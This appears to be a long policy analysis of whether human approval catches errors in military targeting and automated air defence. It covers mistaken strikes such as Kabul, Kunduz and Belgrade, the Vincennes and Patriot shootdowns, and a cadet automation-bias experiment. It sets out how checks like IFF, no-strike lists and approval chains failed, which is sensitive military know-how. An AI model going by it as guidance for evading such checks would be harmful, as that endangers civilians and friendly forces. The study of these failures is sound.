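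Eight hours of watching did so little good because the conclusion still depended mostly on the first judgement, that the car had visited an enemy compound. Evidence should change a belief only to the extent that it is more likely under one explanation than another. Suppose analysts made four independent observations, each twice as likely from a bomber as from an ordinary driver. Together they would multiply the odds by 16. If the initial chance that this Corolla was the bomb car was 1 in 1,000, it would rise to only 1.6 per cent. If it was 1 in 10, it would rise to 64 per cent. The real observations may have been weaker evidence than this example assumes, since an aid worker on his rounds also makes many stops, collects colleagues and carries heavy things carefully.

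The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), a public summary of an inquiry by the Air Force's inspector general, attributes the mistaken strike to execution errors, confirmation bias and communication breakdowns. The inquiry found no violation of law. The listed recommendations include procedures to reduce confirmation bias and a review of how strike teams look for civilians before firing, but not an additional approval step.

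US Central Command had already investigated the strike separately, within two weeks. The partly redacted pages it released in 2023 mention no attempt to check the car's number plate or identify the driver. They do mention that, after the commander had approved the strike, a report arrived that the attackers would wait until the next day. If the report was right, the threat was no longer imminent. The team did not want to lose sight of the car and went ahead. Another approver would have helped by insisting on identifying the car or driver, or on checking the new report, but one who only watched the same screens would have shared the team's fear of letting a bomber through.

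An Israeli case shows the limit of second opinions more clearly. In July 2014, Israeli forces had intelligence that Hamas operatives would meet at a compound in Gaza's harbour. Drone operators saw figures running there and mistook them for the operatives. The figures were boys from one family, and two missiles killed four of them, aged 10 and 11. An intelligence officer later said that children and men run differently and that he'd had a feeling these were adults. Israel's government argued that the forces could not have recognised children in the drone video, although officials accepted that an observer on the ground easily could have. If that is true, a second reviewer of the same video would not have helped, and the force needed another source of information.

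### Lost communications at Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, an AC-130 gunship flew to Kunduz to support ground forces against the Taliban. The crew knew their target, a building, only by its coordinates and a rough description. They thought they were under threat and moved to a wider orbit, which made the targeting sensors less accurate, and the coordinates now led them to an empty field. They looked for a large building nearby and found one about 300 metres to the south, which was a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF).

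The navigator questioned the distance between the field and the compound. A sensor operator aimed at the original coordinates again and got a different building, which was the correct one. He also pointed out that nobody at the first compound, the hospital, was doing anything hostile. The crew asked the ground force to describe the target again and was told that it had an outer wall, several buildings and an arch-shaped gate. At the hospital, the crew could see a gate with a covered overhang. They discussed whether this counted as an arch and decided that it did. They then received clearance to fire, and the attack killed 42 people.

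Equipment failures had stopped the aircraft from sending video or electronic messages, so the ground commander approved a strike on a building he could not see, based on a description that fitted two compounds. The crew could see the hospital, but in infrared, which does not show the colours of a flag or a red emblem.

General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, said in November 2015 that the crew had passed the hospital's coordinates to a headquarters at Bagram about a minute before firing. Staff there had access to the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but did not notice the match. One more tired officer probably would not have made much difference at two in the morning. A computer can compare a pair of coordinates with a list in well under a second, and an automatic alarm would probably have caught this error. A working video link might also have caught it, if the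 commander knew what the right building looked like.

### Pressure of time

In the two attacks by fighter pilots, the person who nominated the target also approved it, and the shot came minutes after the first sighting. Investigators still mostly rejected a lack of time to check as the explanation for the mistakes.

On 14 April 1994, two F-15s patrolling the no-fly zone over northern Iraq picked up two helicopters on radar and could not identify them electronically. The pilots twice reported unknown contacts to an AWACS, a radar surveillance aircraft. Its crew knew that US Army Black Hawks had entered the zone but did not say so. Each F-15 pilot then flew past the helicopters once, at a speed, height and distance that made it unlikely he could read their markings. The lead pilot took the Black Hawks for Hinds, a Soviet-designed type that Iraq flew. The pilots later said they hadn't recognised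 the difference between a Black Hawk's external fuel tanks and a Hind's wing-mounted weapons. They shot down both helicopters and killed all 26 people on board.

GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by the congressional audit office, reports that officials of the operation saw no reason for haste. The helicopters posed no threat to the fighters. Officials had written the rules to slow such encounters down, requiring pilots to report any interception of an unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS. The pilots did not contact that officer. One official suggested that rivalry with F-16 pilots may have contributed to the rush.

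Of the six cases, this one most strongly supports requiring another approval. The officer on the AWACS had the authority to stop the attack, and people a few seats away had information about the friendly helicopters. Still, the original accident board considered the missing call a minor matter because the officer already knew of the interception. He testified that he had not intervened because he did not think the pilots were committed to attacking and had no idea they would act so quickly. A rule that made the pilots wait for his answer would have forced him to make a decision, which being able to listen in did not.

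On the night of 17 April 2002, an F-16 pilot over Tarnak Farm, near Kandahar, saw gunfire on the ground and asked a controller for permission to fire his cannon. The controller told him to stand by, then to hold fire and supply details. The pilot replied that he was acting in self-defence and dropped a 500-pound bomb. The gunfire came from Canadian soldiers on a training exercise that nobody had told him about. The bomb killed four of them and wounded eight. Moments later, he learned that friendly troops were there.

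A joint US-Canadian board blamed the pilots at Tarnak Farm for a failure of flight discipline and found that they could have left the area instead of attacking. Another approver would not have prevented the strike, because the pilot attacked without approval. Armed forces have good reason to let people defend themselves without waiting for permission, but that exception leaves a large gap in any rule requiring a second person's agreement. More time would have helped, because the information the pilots lacked was already on its way.

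In other strikes there was more time than there seemed to be. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, from Geographical Imaginations, recounts that at Uruzgan a gunship that had been following the vehicles warned at 5.31 a.m. that it had fuel for at most five more minutes. That must have pressed the commander to decide. But the gunship left without firing, and the helicopters did not attack until about three hours later. Nobody corrected the mistake in that time. In Kabul, one analyst noticed more movement from the house just before the missile hit, and said there was no time to react. A one-minute pause might have saved people there, but another three weeks of the same checks would not have helped at Belgrade.

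### Doubts that did not reach the approver

The best-recorded case of someone doubting a target before a mistaken strike is Belgrade. An intelligence officer whose normal work had nothing to do with the target heard about the nomination by chance. He remembered seeing information some years earlier that put the directorate a block away from the nominated building. On Tuesday 4 May he telephoned an officer responsible for the target at a military headquarters in Naples and said he was trying to resolve the discrepancy. That evening he found information that supported his doubt, but he didn't manage to pass it on before leaving for two days of training. He did not know that the building was on the list of approved targets.

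He came back on Friday afternoon and learned the attack would take place that night. He could not reach the officer he had spoken to before, and another officer in Naples told him the bomber was already on its way. The people in Europe said afterwards they understood him to mean that the building might not be the directorate's headquarters but was still one of its legitimate sites. Neither he nor they suspected that it was an embassy. No senior manager who could have stopped the attack heard about the problem in time.

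Other doubts were passed on even less effectively. In 1994 the lead F-15 pilot asked his wingman to confirm the identification of the helicopters. The wingman had not been able to identify them but did not say so. At Kunduz the navigator's question led to a new description of the target, but apparently nobody warned the ground commander that the crew had found two buildings. After the first missile in Gaza in 2014, the drone operators were worried about civilians on the public beach and asked by radio about the boundaries of the compound. They seem to have received no answer before the second missile, which killed three of the boys.

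An additional approver helps with this problem only if doubts reach that person. Otherwise, the extra stage is one more point where a warning can get lost. The Belgrade officer needed to be able to phone someone with the power to delay the bomber. At Kunduz, a rule suspending an attack while the target's identity was in question might have worked better than requiring more approvals.

Such a rule can also delay or cancel strikes on valid targets. Investigators of mistakes tend to overlook this because, after a disaster, the one person who had doubts looks right. By Tenet's account, NATO struck many hundreds of targets in the same 78-day campaign with very few errors. If officers had also raised doubts about 50 valid targets, stopping for every doubt would have prevented the embassy bombing but delayed or cancelled 50 valid strikes. No public record gives the number of such doubts.

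### Attacks that people stopped

The clearest documented case of someone calling off a mistaken attack comes from the same operation as the Black Hawk disaster, about a week earlier, apparently on 7 April 1994. F-15 pilots were preparing to engage an Iraqi fighter that they thought was inside the no-fly zone. The Airborne Command Element on the AWACS overheard them and called off the attack. He had worked out that the fighter was outside the zone, and he also suspected that it was bait to draw the F-15s towards other aircraft or missiles.

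He told the pilots to "knock off" the engagement, but they did not respond, and several more attempts failed. He finally ordered them to return to their patrol point or base, and they returned to the patrol point. According to GAO, the operation's air director later listened to the complaints of the F-15 unit's representative and told him that the officer's word was final.

The aircraft was Iraqi, so the mistake was about location rather than identity, but an attack would still have broken the operation's rules. The refusal was effective because the officer had a fact that the pilots lacked, was listening early enough, had the authority to stop them, and kept trying when they ignored him. On 14 April an officer in the same position also heard an interception under way. Information that would have exposed the error was again on board the AWACS, but he expected to have more time and said nothing.

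The helicopter crews at Uruzgan stopped firing after they noticed bright clothing and suspected that women were present, according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*. Many of the passengers were already dead, but a longer attack might also have killed some of the 12 wounded survivors. The crews' orders were based on hours of drone video, yet they stopped within minutes because of what they could see themselves. This is some evidence for leaving the power to stop a strike with whoever has the best view, at least where someone is close enough to see the target clearly.

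Other cases must exist, but few are public. The Joint Civilian Casualty Study (2010), by a team with a leader from Harvard University and analysts from the US military's Joint Center for Operational Analysis, collected examples of troops in Afghanistan who held back or used other tactics, often at greater risk to themselves. The researchers learned of these examples from soldiers in the field. The examples were "rarely reported" because official rules commonly required reports only of bad news. Many commanders told the team that they did not reward restraint because they expected it. The military blacked out the examples before releasing the study.

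### Why mistakes dominate the record

The knock-off incident is public largely because other F-15 pilots shot down two friendly helicopters a week later, and congressional investigators then looked for earlier discipline problems. Even the Air Force's accident board had not known of the order issued after the incident. Without the shootdown, only a few people would probably remember the successful intervention.

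Human approval fails in all six cases in the table because the table includes only attacks that went wrong. This is selection bias, in which the way cases enter a sample distorts what the sample seems to show. An attack that kills the wrong people may be investigated, but when a reviewer correctly refuses an attack, usually nobody visits the site to check whether the refusal was right.

The six strikes are also unusual among mistaken strikes. Their victims included Chinese journalists, American and Canadian soldiers and the staff of an international charity, all of whom had governments or organisations to demand answers. The US military called the Kabul strike righteous until the New York Times investigated it. Strikes that kill farmers in remote villages seldom get this kind of inquiry, and they may have different causes. Misread video or bad records may be more common causes than these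 six cases suggest.

Military investigators wrote most of the accounts, and outsiders could not interview some witnesses. The Defense Department refused to let GAO interview several officials who had handled the disciplinary cases after the Black Hawk attack. The inspector general's report on the Kabul strike is classified, though a summary is public, and Central Command has released only part of its own investigation. AI's role in the school strike in Minab, Iran, was still unclear when Just Security published *A Feasible Precaution Ignored*.

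These cases can therefore show that a particular check failed, and often why, but like the casualty counts, they can't show what share of mistaken nominations reviewers catch. To estimate that share, an armed force would have to log every nomination that a reviewer rejected, with the reason, and later investigate a sample of the rejected targets as carefully as it investigates its worst mistakes.

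## What does automated air defence show about people checking machine identifications?

For decades, air defence crews protecting ships, bases and troops from aircraft and missiles have acted on identifications that come at least partly from a machine, often with a minute or less to decide. Their mistakes don't show how often crews catch the machine's errors either, but some of the equipment records what it detects second by second. Investigators can therefore compare the recorded data with what the crew believed, which they can seldom do for ground targets.

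### How a system classifies a track

A track is the system's running record of one object in the air. Radar measures where the object is and how it moves, but these measurements are rarely enough to identify it. The radar operators on the USS Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, could not tell a large aircraft from a small one.

In identification friend or foe (IFF), the air defence system sends a coded radio signal, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Modes 1 and 2 are military codes. Civil and military aircraft both use Mode 3, so a Mode 3 reply doesn't prove that an aircraft is civilian. A correct reply in Mode 4, which is encrypted, is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly. The lack of a reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft's transponder may have failed.

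The computer can also compare an object's flight profile with stored criteria, such as the speed and descent typical of a certain kind of missile. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, shows the crew the results as icons on a screen, according to MIT Technology Review. An icon alone does not show how closely the object fitted the criteria.

The operating mode determines which steps people carry out. In manual mode, they carry out all of them. In semi-automatic mode, the system classifies the track and recommends a shot, but a person has to fire. In automatic mode, the system fires at whatever meets its criteria unless someone stops it. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, lists Patriot, the Navy's Aegis system and the Phalanx ship-defence gun among weapons that can select and attack targets without a human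 under defined conditions. One ship can use several modes at once. On the day of the shootdown, the Vincennes had one Phalanx gun out of order and the other in automatic mode with "hold fire" switched on, and the captain had to turn a key before the ship could launch its long-range missiles.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai. The flight was 27 minutes late and left from an airport that the Iranian air force also used. Seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes hit the aircraft with two missiles, killing all 290 people aboard.

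The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's findings and his superiors' comments. Analysts used tapes from the ship's combat system, Aegis, to reconstruct what it had shown. The airliner climbed steadily inside its air corridor and sent a Mode 3 code throughout.

The crew's first mistake was to attribute another code to the airliner. Soon after take-off, the sailor responsible for identification selected the aircraft and checked its IFF replies on a separate indicator. This indicator received replies from a set distance, which he had to adjust by hand as the aircraft moved, but he left it alone for almost 90 seconds. It therefore stayed set to the area around the airfield after the Airbus had flown on. A military aircraft on the ground there was probably transmitting,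 and unusual atmospheric conditions could have carried its signal to the ship. The indicator showed a Mode 2 code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Aegis never linked this code to the airliner, but the sailor announced a possible F-14, and a colleague put that label on the large screen in front of the captain, Will Rogers.

The crew had reasons to expect a fighter. Iran had recently moved F-14s to that airport, and there had been intelligence warnings of an attack around the 4 July holiday. In the previous month, US ships in the region had issued 150 radio challenges, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. The pilot did not answer the ship's warnings. He was probably not monitoring the distress frequency during his climb, and the wording did not make clear which aircraft the crew meant.

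One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Unlike the intelligence officer's warning before the Belgrade bombing, this doubt reached the person who could stop the attack. But Rogers was also directing a gun battle, and one of his two main guns had jammed. He had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held off because the ship had detected no radar signals from a fighter.

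In the last minute or so, a sailor began reporting at every break in the talk on the internal network that the aircraft was descending. It was still climbing, and was at nearly 13,000 feet when the ship fired its first missile. The officer who advised Rogers on air threats passed on the report without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He later said he "reacted to people" he considered reliable.

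### Rejecting the machine, or misreading it

Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on its data. Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines* reported that the first leaks had the same emphasis. On this reading, the crew disregarded accurate information from a machine and believed each other, which looks like algorithm aversion. General George Crist, who led US Central Command, thought that the false report that the aircraft was descending may have been pivotal. A psychiatrist and a physiologist from the Navy offered "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, meaning that people under stress unconsciously distort new information to fit what they are sure is happening.

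There is also a good case that the display was at fault, not only the crew. The large screens could not show altitude in real time, so an officer had to find it on a small readout among about a dozen other items. After visiting a mock-up, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, asked for the large screen to show the vital data and whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Fogarty himself asked the Navy to consider showing altitude there, and to look for a way to make the IFF indicator follow the selected aircraft.

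Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* also describes a mix-up over track numbers. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474, but the computer then switched to 4131, the number another US ship, the USS Sides, was using for it. The computer gave 4474 to a US Navy jet far away. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet, but he was asking about the airliner.

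Some of Fogarty's data fit this account. Two minutes before the missiles hit, the number 4474 belonged to an aircraft 110 nautical miles away that was flying at 448 knots. At least two sailors remembered the airliner flying at about that speed, though it never went much above 380 knots. Fogarty ruled out a related fault, in which 4131 would have referred to two aircraft at once. But the old number doesn't easily explain why one sailor kept reporting a descent, because Crist wrote that the sailor's own readout would have shown the airliner climbing. A confusing display and a firm expectation probably both contributed.

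Algorithm aversion is a poor description because Aegis gave no advice about whether the aircraft was an airliner. Crowe pointed out that nobody had claimed it could identify types of aircraft. The crew had entered the track as "unknown, assumed enemy" under a standing rule, and Crowe argued that Rogers would have had to treat the aircraft as a threat even without the F-14 label. Even with every measurement correct, a fully automatic system programmed to fire at any unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings would also have shot down the airliner.

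The crew labelled the aircraft an F-14 because they trusted a machine too much. The code on the indicator was probably genuine but belonged to another aircraft. Within about four minutes, the crew relied too heavily on one display and neglected another. Laboratory experiments can measure these two tendencies separately.

The most useful check that morning was on the Sides, about 18 miles away. Its captain saw the aircraft climbing, detected no fighter radar and judged it no threat. He did not pass this on because, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he assumed that Aegis gave the Vincennes better information than he had. It did, but the Vincennes crew still believed the aircraft was a threat.

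### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery's crew accepted their computer's wrong identification and shot down an RAF Tornado. The aircraft was descending towards its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003 when the computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, got no reply and fired, killing both airmen.

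The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The crew launched the missile themselves, so the battery was not in an automatic firing mode. The inquiry's description of the battery as operating "autonomously" refers to its poor links to its battalion headquarters. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, and the crew had to relay messages through a neighbouring battery.

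They had about one minute and few ways to check the computer:

- They could ask for an IFF reply. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into the battery's equipment.
- They could consult the wider air picture, but without proper data links they had almost none.
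- They could wait. The inquiry found that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The IFF check was weaker than it seems. The computer had already used the lack of a reply as one of its criteria for a hostile missile, so the crew mostly repeated the same test. The five reviews before the Belgrade bombing had much the same problem. Waiting would probably have worked, but the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Waiting might also have killed the crew if the object had been a real anti-radiation missile.

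The inquiry also criticised work that others had done long before that minute. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of only those Iraq was known to have. The crew had trained mainly on generic threats and had been taught little about how to recognise false alarms.

In early April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The public summary by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, omits the battery's mode and what its crew checked. Either the battery was in automatic mode and nobody approved the shot, or someone accepted a false classification, as the Tornado's attackers had. In a third incident, a US aircraft fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy missile site.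 Patriot software could not have caused that error.

The board blamed the friendly-fire incidents on three general shortfalls. IFF Mode 4 had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air defence systems shared far less information than people usually assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's "largely automatic" protocol suited heavy missile attacks, but this war involved nine missile engagements amid about 41,000 coalition sorties.

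Those figures give two different error rates. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 41,000 sorties, or about one in every 20,000. They also fired at nine enemy missiles, so two of their 11 targets, or 18 per cent, were friendly. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles and the batteries had made the same two mistakes, only 0.2 per cent of their targets would have been friendly, and a crew that trusted every alarm would almost always have been right. The Army had taught its crews a level of trust that was reasonable for a war with that many missiles. How far a reviewer should trust an alarm therefore depends on how many real targets there are as well as on the software.

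Trusting the system also had benefits. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles did damage. A crew that always waited for better evidence might have spared both aircraft but let some missiles through.

Accounts differ on how much to blame the automation. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* argues that automation and the speed of the response were probably enough by themselves to cause the Tornado's loss, though working safeguards elsewhere might have prevented it. The Cove attributes the loss to many failures that compounded one another, rather than to a single cause. The British findings fit The Cove's account better, since a Mode 4 reply, tighter criteria or a short delay would each probably have saved the aircraft.

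The proposed remedies mostly gave people more control. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports on an Army briefing that recommended operating the systems manually and making every effort "to avoid autonomous fire units". The Defense Science Board also wanted more operator involvement, but said that this would require new software, displays and training. The crew that shot down the Tornado could already refuse to fire, and a crew with the same icon, the same minute to decide and no other information would gain little from a manual setting.

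### Army and Navy practice

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis as a case of bias arising from an organisation's policies and procedures. The two systems do similar jobs and both can fire automatically, so the comparison highlights how each service trains people and assigns decisions. In 2003 the Army taught its crews to trust the software, whereas in the Navy of 1988, according to Crowe, identifying an aircraft was "still a matter for human judgment".

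The shootdowns do not show that the Navy's approach is safer, because although Patriot crews accepted false identifications from a machine, the crew of the Vincennes made one themselves. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the comparison, similarly concludes from Boeing and Airbus cockpits that different design philosophies carry different risks and none is necessarily perfect.

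In December 2024, another Aegis cruiser, the USS Gettysburg, misidentified two F/A-18s from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman during operations against the Houthis in the Red Sea. It fired at both and hit one. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the investigation found a rapid series of missteps after a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. The Navy had a code word, "Bittersweet", for warning of possible friendly fire, but commanders saw the danger too late to use it. A release that SeaWaves reproduces also cites a lack of integrated training.

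The investigators concluded that the captain's decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", as quoted by Task & Purpose, and that action at multiple levels could have prevented it. He had lost awareness of the situation and his team could not help him regain it, according to Ubiratã Online, a Brazilian news site. The site also reports that the investigators judged him by "the totality of information available" to him. Fogarty had used a more lenient standard in 1988, when he judged Rogers by what Rogers's crew had told him and found that he had acted prudently. Rogers would be judged much more harshly by the later standard, since consoles all around him showed the correct altitude.

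Crews can also make the same error without anyone dying. Ubiratã Online reports that in February 2024 a German warship fired at a US Reaper drone over the Red Sea, and the missiles missed because of a technical fault. A count of lost aircraft would leave out this error, even though the crew's decision was as wrong as if the missiles had hit.

### The 2026 war with Iran

On 2 March 2026, the third day of the war, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three US F-15E fighters over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones, according to US Central Command (Ryan, *Three U.S. F-15Es Downed in Kuwait; All Aircrew Recovered*). All six crew members survived.

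Zee News' *US-made Kuwaiti jet mistakenly shot down 3 US F-15s, finds preliminary probe*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report, says the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 is suspected of firing three missiles at three US F-15s. If so, "air defences" here refers to a fighter jet, not to missile batteries on the ground, as many readers would assume. The case would then belong with the Black Hawk shootdown of 1994, in which pilots misidentified friendly aircraft, and would not be evidence about crews who check an automated battery.

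Another possible case followed on 4 December, when a US F-16 crashed into the Strait of Hormuz. Central Command is investigating whether friendly fire hit the jet, according to a New York Times report quoted in Political Wire's *U.S. Military Is Investigating Friendly Fire in F-16 Downing* (2026). Early findings suggest it did, according to Raw Story's *US fighter jet crash takes humiliating turn* (2026), which cites Air & Space Forces Magazine. The crash should not be counted as a mistake by either a crew or a machine until the investigation is finished.

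### Errors that crews added and errors they missed

The Vincennes had accurate tracking data, but its crew misidentified the airliner as an F-14 and wrongly reported that it was descending. They also failed to catch that the military code came from somewhere else. Three other people supported the sailor who reported the descent, though it is not clear that they reached that conclusion independently, and some of their agreement may date from after the shootdown. Several sailors remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet, but Fogarty found that the airliner passed through that height 33 seconds after the first missile hit it.

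The crew that fired on the Tornado neither corrected the computer's mistake nor added to it, so their approval had the same result as an automatic mode would have had. Accepting a machine's mistake is probably the more common risk when the system is usually right and the crew has no separate information. People are more likely to add errors of their own when the machine supplies measurements for them to interpret.

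Crews also hold fire. The 150 challenges in the month before the Iran Air disaster apparently ended without a mistaken shootdown, though most of the aircraft challenged really were Iranian military aircraft. Checking also created risks. On 8 June 1988 the USS Halyburton challenged an airliner landing at Dubai, and the pilot turned as the ship directed and had a near miss with another civilian aircraft.

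### From aircraft to buildings

The most obvious difference between air defence and most ground targeting is the time available to decide. A Patriot crew that waits may die, whereas someone reviewing a workshop nominated last week can usually take another day at little risk, and so may miss less than someone with one minute. The exception is a dynamic target that seems about to attack, like the car in Kabul, where the fear of waiting was just as strong.

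In other ways, identifications of ground targets are harder to check. Aircraft carry transponders, but clinics have no equivalent. A no-strike list partly fills that gap if it is up to date. Aegis also measured the aircraft's altitude, which could have shown the crew their mistake immediately. With a building, the dispute is usually about how it is used. Software infers this from images, calls and old records, so the reviewer may have no correct value on any screen to check against.

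Feedback is also worse for people who review ground targets. Everyone knew within hours that an airliner was missing, and investigators had the ship's tapes within days. Reviewers of ground targets seldom get such news, so they have less chance to learn when to trust the software.

The Tornado case applies most directly when the reviewer relies on the same evidence as the software. If a program nominates a building partly because it isn't on the no-strike list, a reviewer who consults that list is repeating the program's test, much as the Patriot crew did with IFF. Asking someone who has recently seen the building would be a separate check, and there is often time for it with a deliberate target.

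## What do experiments show about people who receive a machine's target identification?

Experiments can give hundreds of people the same task, make the machine's advice wrong on purpose, and count how often people follow it, whereas investigators of the air defence shootdowns could reconstruct what only a few crews saw and believed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy for future officers, with 702 young members of the public. The cadets gave in to an AI's wrong advice less than half as often. This is encouraging evidence about military reviewers, but the published percentages are easy to misread. The task also differs from approving a list of targets in a way that probably makes people look more careful than they would be when approving real targets.

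### The aircraft task

The subjects had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They learned to look at three features: the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They practised on five images with no time limit and learned after each one whether they were right. They then had 10 or 7 seconds for each of ten more images. In the first five, the researchers partly obscured the features. In the harder five, they hid one feature completely, so nobody could be sure of the answer by looking.

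After answering, the subject saw a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The subject also read a short description of the adviser as either extensively tested and trained for the task or still in testing and training. The subject saw a reminder of the first answer and could keep or change it. The researchers randomly varied the source of the advice, the description of the adviser and whether the advice was correct. In about one trial in nine, the subject received no advice and the first answer stood.

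The advice was therefore right only about half the time, and the "extensively tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others, but the subjects did not know this.

The cadets took part in May 2025. The director of an introductory international relations course that every cadet has to take invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the survey for a tiny amount of course credit. The data on the public come from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn 2023), which reports the same experiment, run in 2022 with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The comparison with West Point uses only the 702 of these adults who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

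### One count, two percentages

The main comparison uses only the easier images, because a careful person could tell that the advice was wrong only in those. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public.

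Most of that difference comes from the denominators. The higher percentages are shares of only those trials in which the AI was wrong. The lower percentages seem to be shares of all the easier trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and nobody could have followed wrong advice. The published total of 516 trials fits this reading, since 236 cadets with five easier images each and AI advice on four ninths of them would give about 524.

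| Easier images with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| All trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Trials with wrong advice, if half were wrong | about 258 | about 796 |
| Switches as a share of trials with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| Adjusted estimate (95% confidence interval) | 8.3% (4.4–12.1%) | 18.2% (15.0–21.3%) |
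| Did not switch after correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The higher pair of figures is the better guide to how people respond to a machine's mistakes, because the lower pair depends heavily on how often the machine makes them. If the AI had been wrong in one trial out of 20 and cadets had still followed 8 per cent of its wrong advice, their lower figure would have been 0.4 per cent, a tenth of what it was, even though they were no more careful.

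Even the 8.3 per cent figure differs from the share of the AI's errors that would have survived a cadet's review. Suppose the AI wrongly calls a friendly aircraft an enemy. A cadet who first answered "friendly" and then switches to "enemy" counts as showing automation bias. A cadet who had already answered "enemy" and keeps that answer is just as wrong, but under the researchers' definitions he seems to count as having correctly rejected bad advice, because he did not change his answer.

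The practice images give a rough estimate of how many subjects were wrong before any advice came. Cadets were right on 77 per cent of these images and the public on 52 per cent. If cadets did equally well on their first answers to the easier test images, 23 per cent of those answers were wrong. Adding the 8 per cent who switched gives a wrong final answer in about 31 per cent of the trials with wrong advice. For the public, the same calculation gives 66 per cent. Subjects probably did worse against the clock than in practice, so the true figures may be higher. On this estimate, a cadet would have caught about seven in ten of the AI's errors. Counting only the 8.3 per cent who switched would put that figure above nine in ten. Most of the errors that cadets missed would have come from those who had misread the aircraft before seeing the AI's advice.

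### What counted as rejecting correct advice

Kahn and colleagues report that both groups showed algorithm aversion in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make it far more common than automation bias. They conclude that people were more likely to discount correct advice than to accept incorrect advice, but the way they coded the answers does not support this.

The study counted subjects as following the AI's advice only if they switched to it. If a subject answered "friendly", read that the AI had also answered "friendly", and kept the answer, the study appears to have counted this as rejecting correct advice. If the AI was right in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials, the 229 cases of "aversion" make up 89 per cent of the trials in which it was right. The cadets had identified 77 per cent of the practice images correctly, so they can't have disagreed with correct advice that often,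 and most of the 229 must be cases in which they agreed with the AI.

The researchers partly acknowledge the problem, writing that their measure cannot fully separate distrust of the system from other reasons for not switching, such as confidence in one's first answer. But the problem also undermines their finding that cadets and the public are equally averse. Cadets' first answers were right more often, so a larger part of their 44 per cent is probably plain agreement, and they may have rejected correct advice less often than the public did. Measuring that would require counting only the trials in which the AI was right and the subject's first answer was wrong.

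Rejecting correct advice can cause a wrongful strike, as with the commander who overruled the software and hit the clinic. In the aircraft task, a person can end up attacking a friendly aircraft by accepting a false "enemy" label or by overruling a correct "friendly" one. Accepting a false "friendly" label or overruling a correct "enemy" one lets an enemy go. The published totals do not separate these cases, so readers cannot tell how many of the cadets' 20 switches would have led to an attack on their own side.

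According to the official investigation, the USS Vincennes's Aegis combat system had not identified the Iranian airliner as civilian. Kahn and colleagues write that it had, and they offer the case as an example of overruling a correct label.

### Why the cadets did better

The cadets were better at the task than the public, who scored 52 per cent in practice. That is barely above guessing in a choice between two labels, so the public had little to lose by taking advice.

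Suppose a person's own answer is right with probability *p*, an adviser's is right with probability *q*, and their mistakes are independent. If they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the odds that it is the person are *p*(1 − *q*) to *q*(1 − *p*). Switching to the adviser's answer therefore improves the person's chance of being right only when *q* is greater than *p*. Someone who is right 52 per cent of the time should defer to almost any competent adviser, while a cadet who is right 77 per cent of the time should defer only to an adviser who is right more often than that. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore reflect better skill at recognising aircraft rather than a different attitude to machines.

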